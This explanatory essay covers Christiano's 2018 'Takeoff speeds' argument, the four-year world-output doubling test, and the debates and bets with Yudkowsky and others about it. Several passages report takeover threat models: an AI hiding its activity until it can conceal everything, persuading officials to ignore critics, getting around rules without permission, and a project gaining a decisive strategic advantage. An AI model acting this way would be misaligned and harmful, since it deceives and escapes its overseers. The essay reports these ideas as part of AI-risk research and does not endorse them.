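# Paul Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" (2018) and the four-year doubling test for slow AI takeoff

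## The dispute before 2018 and the four-year doubling test

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. AI risk researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how abrupt that period will be. Much of the argument concerns the years before anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Some expect AGI to arrive in a world that earlier AI has changed little, while others expect weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defended the second view in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and tied it to a test that anyone with figures for world output can apply.

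The answer affects what people can usefully do in advance. In a fast takeoff, the first group to build AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, so a great deal depends on how well that group has prepared. In a slow takeoff, governments and rival firms will have lived with powerful AI for some years before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano expected plans for safe AGI to be carried out in a world already in upheaval. He thought many of his colleagues were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to win.

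### From the FOOM debate to AI Impacts

The best-known early round of this argument took place on a blog in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, over whether an AI could "foom", or improve its own abilities very quickly. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

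Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. To Hanson's knowledge, the person who had come closest to trying it was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected growth to speed up across a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy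 one another. He also argued that first movers had gained less from each great transition than from the one before. He estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution raised Western Europeans' relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people make better tools. Kaj Sotala illustrates the point in his summary of the debate, which the same book includes. Suppose a team makes one component of its work 50 percent better. If that component accounts for 5 percent of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25 percent, and the process has a much better chance of continuing. Engelbart could make copying and pasting easier, but he could not improve the brains that came up with the ideas. An AI that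 redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to make improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. It could also do the intellectual work that a company like UberTool has to get from outside, so a single project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson was not persuaded, and answered that economies already contain many loops of mutual improvement that do not produce accelerating growth, and that minds resemble cities, which improve a piece at a time.

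Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become much faster, and disagreed mainly about whether it would be local to one project. Yudkowsky took Hanson's extrapolation from earlier transitions to imply an economy that doubles every month, and objected that a self-improving AI would not be limited even to that rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, so the gradualist case needed a version that did not depend on uploading.

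In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long machines take to go from roughly human-level intelligence to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano used the same words differently. He defined a "slow" takeoff by what happens before AI reaches its full power, and it can be over in a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

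The day before Christiano's essay appeared, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), its own assessment of the case for a sudden jump. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A 2007 jump in computer chess, for example, equaled a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on any measure people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It left out measures that go from zero to something, since every new invention produces one.

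AI Impacts then examined the reasons to think AGI might be an exception, and found none that justified putting the chance of a large jump above that low base rate. One reason was that developers can copy a finished AI system cheaply, so a single success might put a huge number of AGIs into the world at once. But the same is true of any software, and a new audio player causes no upheaval, since it replaces a slightly worse one that everyone already has. On recursive self-improvement, AI Impacts observed that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It said that quantitative models showing an unusually fast and persistent loop could change its mind, and it called the question open. A low base rate is weaker evidence if AGI differs in kind from earlier technologies, as Yudkowsky believed. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018)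 explained that she had started the collection because years of argument had changed few minds. She thought someone could take over the world without a sudden step in technology, but that this was less likely.

### What the test says

Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This is usually read strictly, so the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. He also claimed that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, and so on for other pairs. "World output" here is gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' GDP.

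The word "slow" is confusing at first, because if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes possible on the same date either way, AI changes the world *sooner* in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In a slow takeoff, the weaker systems that come first already have large effects. Christiano thought that before any AI could drive growth of 100 percent a year, a lesser AI would drive growth of, say, 50 percent, and that the gap between them would probably be a matter of years. He still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, was very likely.

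Yudkowsky disliked this way of putting it. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on the essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published with the conversation that followed. He pointed out that people who believe in slow takeoff usually also think superintelligence is further off, so their view generally puts AI's large effects later, and he called it disingenuous to suggest otherwise. He has a point about timing, but it doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which is about what the world will look like when superintelligence arrives, whatever the year.

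Output that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2. Doubling in four years therefore requires growth of about 18.9 percent a year, and doubling in eight years requires about 9.1 percent. At 3 percent, close to the world economy's recent growth rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

| Growth in successive years (%) | Output multiplied over the four years before the last | Result |
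|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 100 | 2.69 | Passes: slow takeoff |
| 3, 3, 5, 20, 100 | 1.34 | Fails: fast takeoff |
| 3, 12, 14, 16, 18, 100 | 1.75 | Fails: fast takeoff |

The first path narrowly passes the test. By the end of the 30 percent year, output is 1.97 times its starting level, so the four-year doubling finishes only during the 50 percent year. Anyone waiting for the doubling as a warning would get less than a year of notice, although growth rates would have looked extraordinary for several years. The second path is the kind of world Christiano's opponents had in mind, in which only one strange year precedes the explosion.

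The third path counts as fast because output does not quite double before the jump, even though four years of growth between 12 and 18 percent would be a transformation by any ordinary standard. The test is therefore demanding for Christiano's side.

Steadily accelerating growth easily passes the four-year doubling test. Suppose growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with output, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. An eight-year doubling is then followed by doublings of four years, two years and one year. The last three doublings take seven years in total. So a takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense and still take the world from unusually fast growth to annual doubling within a decade.

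Christiano chose economic output as a barometer of AI's impact, though he did not think growth was what mattered most about advanced AI. Incredibly powerful AI would have many consequences, and faster growth is a simple one that statisticians already track. He expected other large effects, including military advantages, to move roughly with growth. Most objections to the test are to this assumption.

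### Has output ever jumped like this before?

A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition is a one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling. The same pattern can occur on any timescale, so one can search history for times when the world economy doubled in *n* years without first having doubled in 4*n* years or less. AI Impacts did this in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), using a table of historical GWP from Wikipedia. Most of the table comes from estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong made in 1998, which reach back a million years.

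AI Impacts found two cases, both prehistoric or nearly so. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which includes the beginnings of farming, output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts was less sure of this second case because the records are sparse, and supported it with a rough calculation. Late in the preceding era, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

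World output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, and it had not doubled in the twelve centuries just before. This episode does not quite count, because output had doubled in the twelve centuries ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth looks partly like recovery.

The two positive cases are weak evidence, because nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC. The early figures rest largely on population estimates, with output per person held roughly constant, so they mostly reflect population growth between points thousands of years apart. Christiano had chosen the four-to-one ratio expecting it to exceed any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed him to the search, he accepted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better data would make both accelerations look less abrupt. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because it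 passes the test in these data. Fast takeoff would thus be rare by historical standards but perhaps not unique, and its likeliest precedent is the arrival of farming.

### Objections to output as the measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of that search, came to think the test drew attention to the wrong thing. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that people who worry about AI risk should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Some set of AI capabilities will speed up the economy after a delay, and some set may also bring about the point of no return after a delay of its own. There is no obvious reason for the two sets, or the two delays, to match. He defined a speed-up as growth of 9 percent a year or more, which is about the rate of an eight-year doubling.

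He gave several ways the point of no return could come first. AI has to be cheaper than workers to automate ordinary jobs worldwide, but an AI acting as the power behind a political faction could be worth using even if it cost a million dollars a day. Speeding up the world economy probably requires designing new products and then building factories to make them, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market. An AI with bad aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring the small group of people worried about it.

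Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and the rest of the world could do little to reverse this. Growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo inferred from this analogy that the decisive events would again come before the growth.

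Christiano disagreed on both counts. According to Kokotajlo, he argued that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms can deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. He also replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700 in the countries doing the conquering. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by about 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo granted that the example was weaker than he had thought, but kept his conclusion. That seems right, because short product cycles are a better answer to the point about slow factories than to the point about quick coups, which don't need factories.

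Matthew Barnett, commenting on the same post, gave a reason from economic history to think that output is an even slower indicator. Technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo forced firms into costly reorganisation, and growth can fall for a while before it rises. One response is to use more than one measure. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how quickly AI improves near human level from how quickly its impact on the world increases. Christiano's test measures only the impact, and a gradual improvement in AI could in principle show up in output all at once.

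A more technical difficulty is that "world output" becomes hard to measure when some prices collapse. To compare output between years, statisticians have to value a basket of different goods. Suppose that AI makes half of the basket (by value) much cheaper to produce, the other half doesn't change, and people keep consuming the two halves in the same proportions. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 55 percent of what it used to, and the same resources produce 1.82 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs slightly more than 50 percent of what it used to, and output rises by a factor of 2.00. A thousandfold difference in productivity changes measured output by only about a tenth, because the part of the economy that improves most slowly limits total output.

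One defence of the test is that the slow part of the basket holds back both doublings. If housing and haircuts delay the four-year doubling, they should delay the one-year doubling too, and the test depends only on which comes first. But Christiano wanted to use the test to judge whether the most powerful AI will emerge in a world where extreme things are already happening. If bottlenecks can keep a great deal of progress from showing up in measured growth, science or warfare might change beyond recognition while that growth stayed ordinary, so a failed test would not show that the world had been calm.

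Yudkowsky's objection goes further, since he doubts that output will grow any faster as AGI approaches. He wrote in the 2021 commentary that he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling.

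Yudkowsky's reason was that regulation and bureaucracy, rather than technology, often hold the economy back. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little. Self-driving cars do not help if officials keep them off the roads. Countries could raise output enormously today by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to. He expected such barriers to hold until some AI could get around them without anyone's permission.

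The best reply is based on competition between countries. Rules that slow a country's growth a little can last for decades, but they are harder to keep when a neighbour has dropped them and is growing at 20 or 30 percent a year, particularly if its military budget is growing with its economy. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Covid, an emergency in which regulators largely kept to their usual pace. It is a fair warning about how governments behave under pressure, but an imperfect parallel, because a country that approved vaccines a few months late did not fall permanently behind its rivals.

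The disagreement comes down to whether AI valuable enough to make governments change their rules will exist for several years before AI that can ignore those rules. Yudkowsky did not claim this was impossible, and he described a scenario in which someone uses a language model to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and new housing, and world output doubles over four years. His scenario passes Christiano's test, but everyone in it still dies when AGI arrives.

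## The essay's arguments for continuity and the replies to them

Christiano argues from two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a cruder version of a technology is easier to make. The second is that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, the world will already have changed enormously by the time the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano thought this pattern had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and he spent most of the essay answering reasons to think AGI would be another. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

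The argument also requires the slightly worse AI to come years earlier, because an economy needs years to double. Yudkowsky pointed out that a nearly critical nuclear pile did precede the first critical one at the University of Chicago, but only by about an hour. He could therefore accept the first premise and deny that the conclusion followed from it.

### Ninety-five percent of the technology

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the second premise. In his published commentary with Christiano, he complained that the essay kept appealing to the intuition that an earlier design with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He argued that technology has to produce ability, which then has to produce effects in the world, and that there can be a threshold at either step. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and got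 10 percent of its transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. Some thresholds lie outside the machine. An AI has a reason to behave itself until it can hide everything it is doing, even if it can already hide 95 percent.

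Christiano replied that large jumps happen mostly in fields where few people work and little money is at stake. Where many well-funded groups compete, they have already taken the easy gains. In a follow-up conversation a week later, he, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate the size of the jump in Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaGo's strongest successor stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years' worth of progress in about five. After allowing for extra computing power and inflated ratings, he raised his estimate of how far Go had jumped ahead of schedule from five or six years to roughly ten. That is close to the size of jump that AI Impacts had found to be rare. Christiano attributed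 the jump to Go's having received little attention, which made it easy for a large laboratory to overtake individual programmers.

Christiano said something similar about the Wright Flyer, which engineers had to improve a great deal before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. He treated the atomic bomb as a harder case, calling it the outer limit of what looked plausible. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of world munitions spending. Yudkowsky answered that even the bomb could be made to look like business as usual by plotting destruction per dollar instead of per bomb.

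The warning about choosing the graph afterwards is reasonable. Christiano's rule is less vulnerable to this problem than it might seem, because one can count the people and money in a field beforehand. But the rule still requires a forecast that AGI will come from a crowded field.

### Whether the path to AGI is a secret

Yudkowsky attacked that forecast, charging that the essay assumes a world without secrets about AGI. He meant "secret" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of something valuable that people could find out but few know. In a world without such secrets, all the major players know which research leads to AGI and roughly what it will earn, and they have already invested accordingly. Nobody could then spend a billion dollars on the crucial line of research before someone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible, and that the chip industry looks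 something like it. But he thought big advances more often came from a neglected corner of a large field. When the Wright brothers flew, the world was spending plenty on better ways to travel but very little on anything like their machine.

In a November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that this was a "load-bearing assumption" of his view. He expected far more people to be working on whatever led to transformative AI than were working on language models in 2021, a field he considered three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. He thought the winning approach did not have to be the most profitable one at the time, because investors would pay for its promise. He said that a big AI application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view, and that he would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research ever jumped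 from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

The November exchange had begun with a possible counterexample, EfficientZero. This system, built outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. Yudkowsky at first thought this plainly refuted Christiano's view of present-day AI. But MuZero had reached higher scores with its 200 million frames, and the writer Gwern Branwen estimated the real gain in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Because almost no money depends on learning Atari games quickly, the episode is better evidence of how easily people overestimate a jump than of how AGI will arrive.

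### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of what humans have but have done far less than 10 percent as much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* scales this transition to AI's history. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about 7 million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, takeoff would be fast, because a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output.

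Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and hardly at all for doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes might have made them far better at both. AI developers, by contrast, always care about usefulness and will make such changes as soon as they can. Astral Codex Ten's essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but only because management had ignored something obvious.

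Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look different when people are aiming for generality, but he thought Christiano's answer didn't address another lesson of the example. Natural selection works through small genetic changes, and not very many of them separate humans from their ape-like ancestors. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough to build nuclear reactors. So for some designs, a small change brings a very wide gain in ability, whatever the designer was aiming at. AI developers might come across one of these designs before their more limited systems have had time to change the economy.

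Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part in the 2021 discussions, doubted both halves of Christiano's answer. He was unsure that selection for culture would have made the human transition gradual. If animals copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong, and at 95 percent, about twenty. A small improvement in copying therefore lets a group accumulate much more knowledge. Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple, powerful changes to their systems, and gave this a probability of only 30 percent. The field had dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*, and training, which researchers understand poorly, now determines most of what a network can do. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

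Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that Christiano's answer only requires developers to select for usefulness, which evolution did not do, and does not require them to be cleverer than evolution. Shah's reply addresses Ngo's worry about oversights better than Ngo's point about copying. If usefulness itself rises steeply once some ability passes a certain level, selecting for usefulness will not make the rise gradual.

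The two sides also disagreed about what had changed in the brain between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano thought the difference was mostly size, or more of the same changes already under way in primates. Yudkowsky objected that if extra neurons reliably made animals more intelligent, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a big brain is a smaller burden for a big body. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He concluded that our ancestors had acquired better algorithms, which made extra neurons more useful. Cotra suggested that intelligence might not have helped dinosaurs very much, and pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses than humans. Christiano added that chimpanzees were already very clever for animals, so if there was a threshold, it probably came well before humans. The disagreement matters for AI because Yudkowsky said that intelligence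 would be less dangerous in a world where adding more of the same ingredients predictably produced more of the same results.

In November he offered another version of the comparison. For nearly all of history, cheetahs could outrun humans. An investor who cared only about running would have funded better muscles and tendons and ignored humans until they were about to build cars. AGI research might likewise look like a poor investment until very late. Christiano replied that he was less interested in when AGI would make a better robot than in when it could help people *design* better robots, or better AI. Evolution has no parallel to this, since early humans could not help natural selection produce better runners.

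### Insights, generality and deployment

Some people expect a fast takeoff because they think AGI is only one key insight away. Christiano answered that technologies have not usually developed this way, and that AI in particular had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a counterexample. Christiano doubted that its arrival would be easy to see on a graph of translation quality over time. In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more basic objection. An algorithm that can do science as well as humans without enormous computing power either exists or does not, and he did not see why the modest effects of past innovations should be evidence about which is true. Those effects are only indirect evidence, in that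 they suggest inventors usually find a weak version of a good idea first.

A related argument concerns the possibility that an AI must pass some threshold of generality before it can learn anything at all, and improves rapidly after that. Christiano expected that if generality is so valuable, developers would accept slower or more expensive systems to reach the threshold early, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible. But it does not show how long those systems would stay weak. If a laboratory responds to an exciting result by using a hundred times as much computing power, the weak period may be shorter than the several years that Christiano's test requires.

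On deployment, Christiano answered that today's AI is slow to put to use, very powerful AI will be quick, and there will be something in between. Yudkowsky replied, as described earlier, that officials would keep useful AI out of housing and medicine. Cotra and Christiano thought those were the wrong industries to watch. They expected AI to be used first in chip design, factories, data centres and shipping, where customers and regulators get in the way less. Yudkowsky was more sympathetic to this, and said that if the production of computing power quadrupled from 2.5 percent of world output, it would start to look like part of his own story. That quadrupling would raise total output by less than 10 percent, far too little to pass the four-year doubling test.

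Christiano also considered whether a single training run might produce a system far beyond anything in use. He argued that if investors would pay some amount to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth paying half as much for one that could merely transform it, and collecting six months of huge profits. Yudkowsky thought this assumed its conclusion, since half the money buys something nearly as valuable only if there are no thresholds. The argument also assumes that the weaker AI does what its owners want. Yudkowsky could imagine a company selling a superhuman translator for those six months and making a great deal of money without coming close to doubling world output.

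The essay's remaining arguments drew less disagreement. Christiano did not expect AGI to appear as a side effect of other work, understanding of the world to come all at once, or output to jump when the last human leaves a process. Yudkowsky agreed with the first point and said the last poorly described how cars had replaced horses.

### Nuclear piles and crossover points

Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 that recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff. Christiano answered that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave like that, citing the example of a nuclear pile. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause more fissions, and the multiplication factor *k* is the average number that each one causes. A chain reaction is *k*ⁿ times its original size after *n* generations,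 so a small difference in *k* can lead to a very different outcome. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if *k* is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001.

For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement allows the AI to find. Self-improvement dies out if *k* is below one and compounds if it is above one.

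However, growth is not necessarily fast once *k* exceeds one. At *k* = 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds of improvement, which is nearly two years if each round takes a day and about a month if each takes an hour. A sudden explosion requires either very short rounds or a *k* that rises well above one.

A pile with *k* just below 1 is still useful if neutrons keep arriving from outside, because each one causes 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total. In the comparison with AI, human researchers' ideas correspond to these neutrons. With *k* at 0.5, AI would double what their ideas achieve, and at 0.9 it would multiply it by ten. So even under the nuclear comparison, AI would have a large effect on research before it could do without people, unless *k* rose too quickly for anyone to use the systems in between. Yudkowsky expected it to rise quickly. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their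 own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is a very short time for evolution, and he thought the equivalent for AI might be a month.

Christiano preferred to compare how fast humans and AI can improve AI. He supposed that human researchers double AI's capability every year and that AI can do a growing share of their work. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. AI would overtake the researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the doubling under way then should take about a year. The next might take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI should overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

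If that pattern continued until it reached some physical limit, all the later doublings would fit into one more year. In the September follow-up, Christiano said the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was one in which AI simply replaced human researchers at this crossover, having had little effect on the physical economy before then. He thought it unlikely because people and AI working together should be faster than AI alone, which would bring some of the acceleration forward. But in that scenario, research could speed up quite smoothly and the world would still fail his economic test.

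Christiano and Cotra also discussed how long a given AI would need to reach superintelligence by itself. Christiano guessed that this time was roughly halving every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would exist about thirteen years before one that needed two hours, and would finish long before the faster one was built. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky instead thought most systems would never reach superintelligence, however long they ran, and that the first that could would need very little time. Christiano thought the first would need so long that nobody would bother to run it.

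Christiano's argument assumes that AI research has a speed, and that AI's contribution to the research gradually rises past that of humans. Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of this progress. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, but Yudkowsky doubted that it measured anything important. The argument also assumes that people will use AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to do this for a long time and then changed their minds.

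Yudkowsky assumes that general intelligence needs several parts working together, and that a system missing one part is not much help in building the next system. In November he compared supplying the missing part to adding a gear to a machine, which then starts to move, perhaps slowly at first. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50 percent and having everything happen 50 percent faster. Cotra noticed that he allowed the final stage to last a couple of years, which was close to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky and Christiano differed more about how much the earlier systems would have done by then.

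### What follows for strategy

Christiano thought the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. In his view, creating powerful competitors with different goals could easily spoil the future whether takeoff is fast or slow. He thought speed mattered more for deciding what to work on, and he agreed that preparing in advance is more useful if takeoff is fast.

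According to Astral Codex Ten's essay, researchers in a fast takeoff have to finish the theory of alignment without being able to test it on anything similar. In a slow takeoff they can experiment on AI slightly below human level, but the outcome depends on competition between many states and companies, with nobody in charge. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore put more effort into influencing governments and companies, and less into getting every technical detail right beforehand. Yudkowsky expected the extra time to help little. He thought that even if developers saw a warning and stopped to fix the problem, they would fail and somebody else would carry on.

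A slow takeoff may not prevent one group from taking over. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He claimed that several times in the last three centuries, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. At the faster pace, thirty years of progress would take about four months to three years, and a leading project might well be that far ahead.

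Spying, copying and hiring away staff might also speed up, which would weaken this argument by shrinking leads. In the essay, Christiano also replies that a rival could have spent less money earlier on a weaker AI, gained a large military advantage, and taken the leader's resources. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if the weaker AI is nearly as good at war, which takes the dispute back to the 95 percent. In the November exchange, Christiano also argued that large coalitions can raise more money and hire more people than small ones, and will usually beat them. He estimated that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware, so a project with the best software would still need a lot of hardware to compete. He allowed for an exception if adding researchers does little to speed up innovation and some projects have much better software than others. Coalitions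 also take time to form, and the rivals would have about four months at the fastest pace Kokotajlo considered.

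## The bets and forecasts, and how they turned out

In September 2021, after days of arguing, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano offered to forecast any topic Yudkowsky chose, from robotics to programmers' wages, and let him bet against the forecast. Yudkowsky found almost nothing he wanted to bet against, and much of their published conversation with Cotra is about why.

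### Why betting was hard

Christiano and Yudkowsky made similar forecasts when looking only a few years ahead. If Christiano extended a trend line by three years, Yudkowsky usually expected it to continue too. On many other questions, Yudkowsky deferred to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. He had accepted their estimate that AlphaGo had a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol. He disagreed with them firmly only about the last stage before AGI, when it would be too late to settle a bet.

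Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards, but he couldn't say which. He wanted to bet on breaks across a whole set of trends, if Christiano would offer good enough odds. Cotra suggested betting on MATH, a set of competition problems used to test AI, or on six such benchmarks together. Yudkowsky held back because Christiano might make the same forecast as him. He might have done well if he had bet on faster progress on MATH. AI's first year of progress on it was far faster than professional forecasters had predicted, as a trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later pointed out.

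This frustrated Christiano, because Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reason as Christiano does are surprised by what happens. Christiano said that if this were true, it should show up in predictions, and that if their methods agreed about everything until the end, neither of them could claim the better track record. Yudkowsky replied that they really disagreed about sudden, messy events, which people would call predictable afterwards. That is a good reason to write forecasts down beforehand, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to do so.

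The four-year doubling was an obvious thing to bet on, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end. When he raised it again in 2022, Christiano suggested paying him once there was clearly no time left for four years of fast growth. That might happen if the economy grew 50 percent in one year after growing less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano called the arrangement unsatisfying and said he was open to a better one.

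### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that future events would settle, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

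They competed for credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that his rival did. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84 percent, a ratio of about 1.10. Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. He withdrew this when a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question.

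Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal unlikely, but traders on a prediction market were less doubtful. Soon after Christiano published the terms, one trader reported pushing the market's price down from 58 percent to 40 percent. The traders' forecast was therefore more accurate than Yudkowsky's, which was more accurate than Christiano's.

Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. It might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than the steady scaling of machine learning does. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. His views would change less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. But he thought the bet had little bearing on his essay's main claim, that progress is continuous in crowded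 fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. A shift from 30 to 50 percent therefore looks large for the evidence he described.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model of its own had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the same five in both cases and just enough for gold. Christiano had said on the prediction market that only the 2025 contest could still decide the bet. He conceded, and the market paid out on 9 December.

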